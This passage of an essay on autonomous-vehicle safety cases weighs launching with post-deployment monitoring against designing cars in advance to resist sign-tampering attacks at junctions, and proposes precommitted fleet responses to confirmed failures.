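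Wagner and Carlan favour an approach they call a positive trust balance. They think it is unrealistic to demand conclusive proof before launch that a car meets its risk target, because the most important evidence comes from large-scale operation. A developer should be able to launch based on careful engineering, testing and a sound safety culture, then monitor the cars and correct the safety argument as evidence arrives. If a measurement shows that a claim in the argument is false, the operator may have to ground the fleet while it finds the cause.

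The case for monitoring is good when false signs are accidental. Storm damage to signs is unrelated to the car's weaknesses, and what the operator learns from the resulting near misses applies to the next storm. Designing for every possible false cue could also make cars so hesitant that they block junctions or cause rear-end collisions. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues list overzealous guards among the objections to their own monitoring argument.

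Monitoring is much weaker against an attack, because the operator learns of the attack only after a car has failed. The person in the junction also had no say in the decision. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a car's occupants and other road users bear the risk, while the engineers who build the car judge whether that risk is acceptable.

The two views differ less than they seem to, because Wagner and Carlan also reject justifying low safety goals at launch with the promise that later updates will fix the faults. I think the developer should design the car to withstand any attack that researchers have published and that is easy to stop, and rely on monitoring for the rest. At our junction, that means updating maps quickly and having the car approach slowly whenever it can't confirm who has priority. Both measures should be in place before the car carries passengers.

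Wagner and Carlan admit that it is difficult to balance safety against keeping the service running when deciding how to respond to a failed claim. That decision is easier to make before launch than after a crash. The developer could commit to having every car slow down, within an hour of a single confirmed failure to give way at an altered sign, at all junctions where its priority depends on the same kind of evidence. If the same pattern then caused a failure at another junction, the operator would suspend the service until engineers had found the cause.
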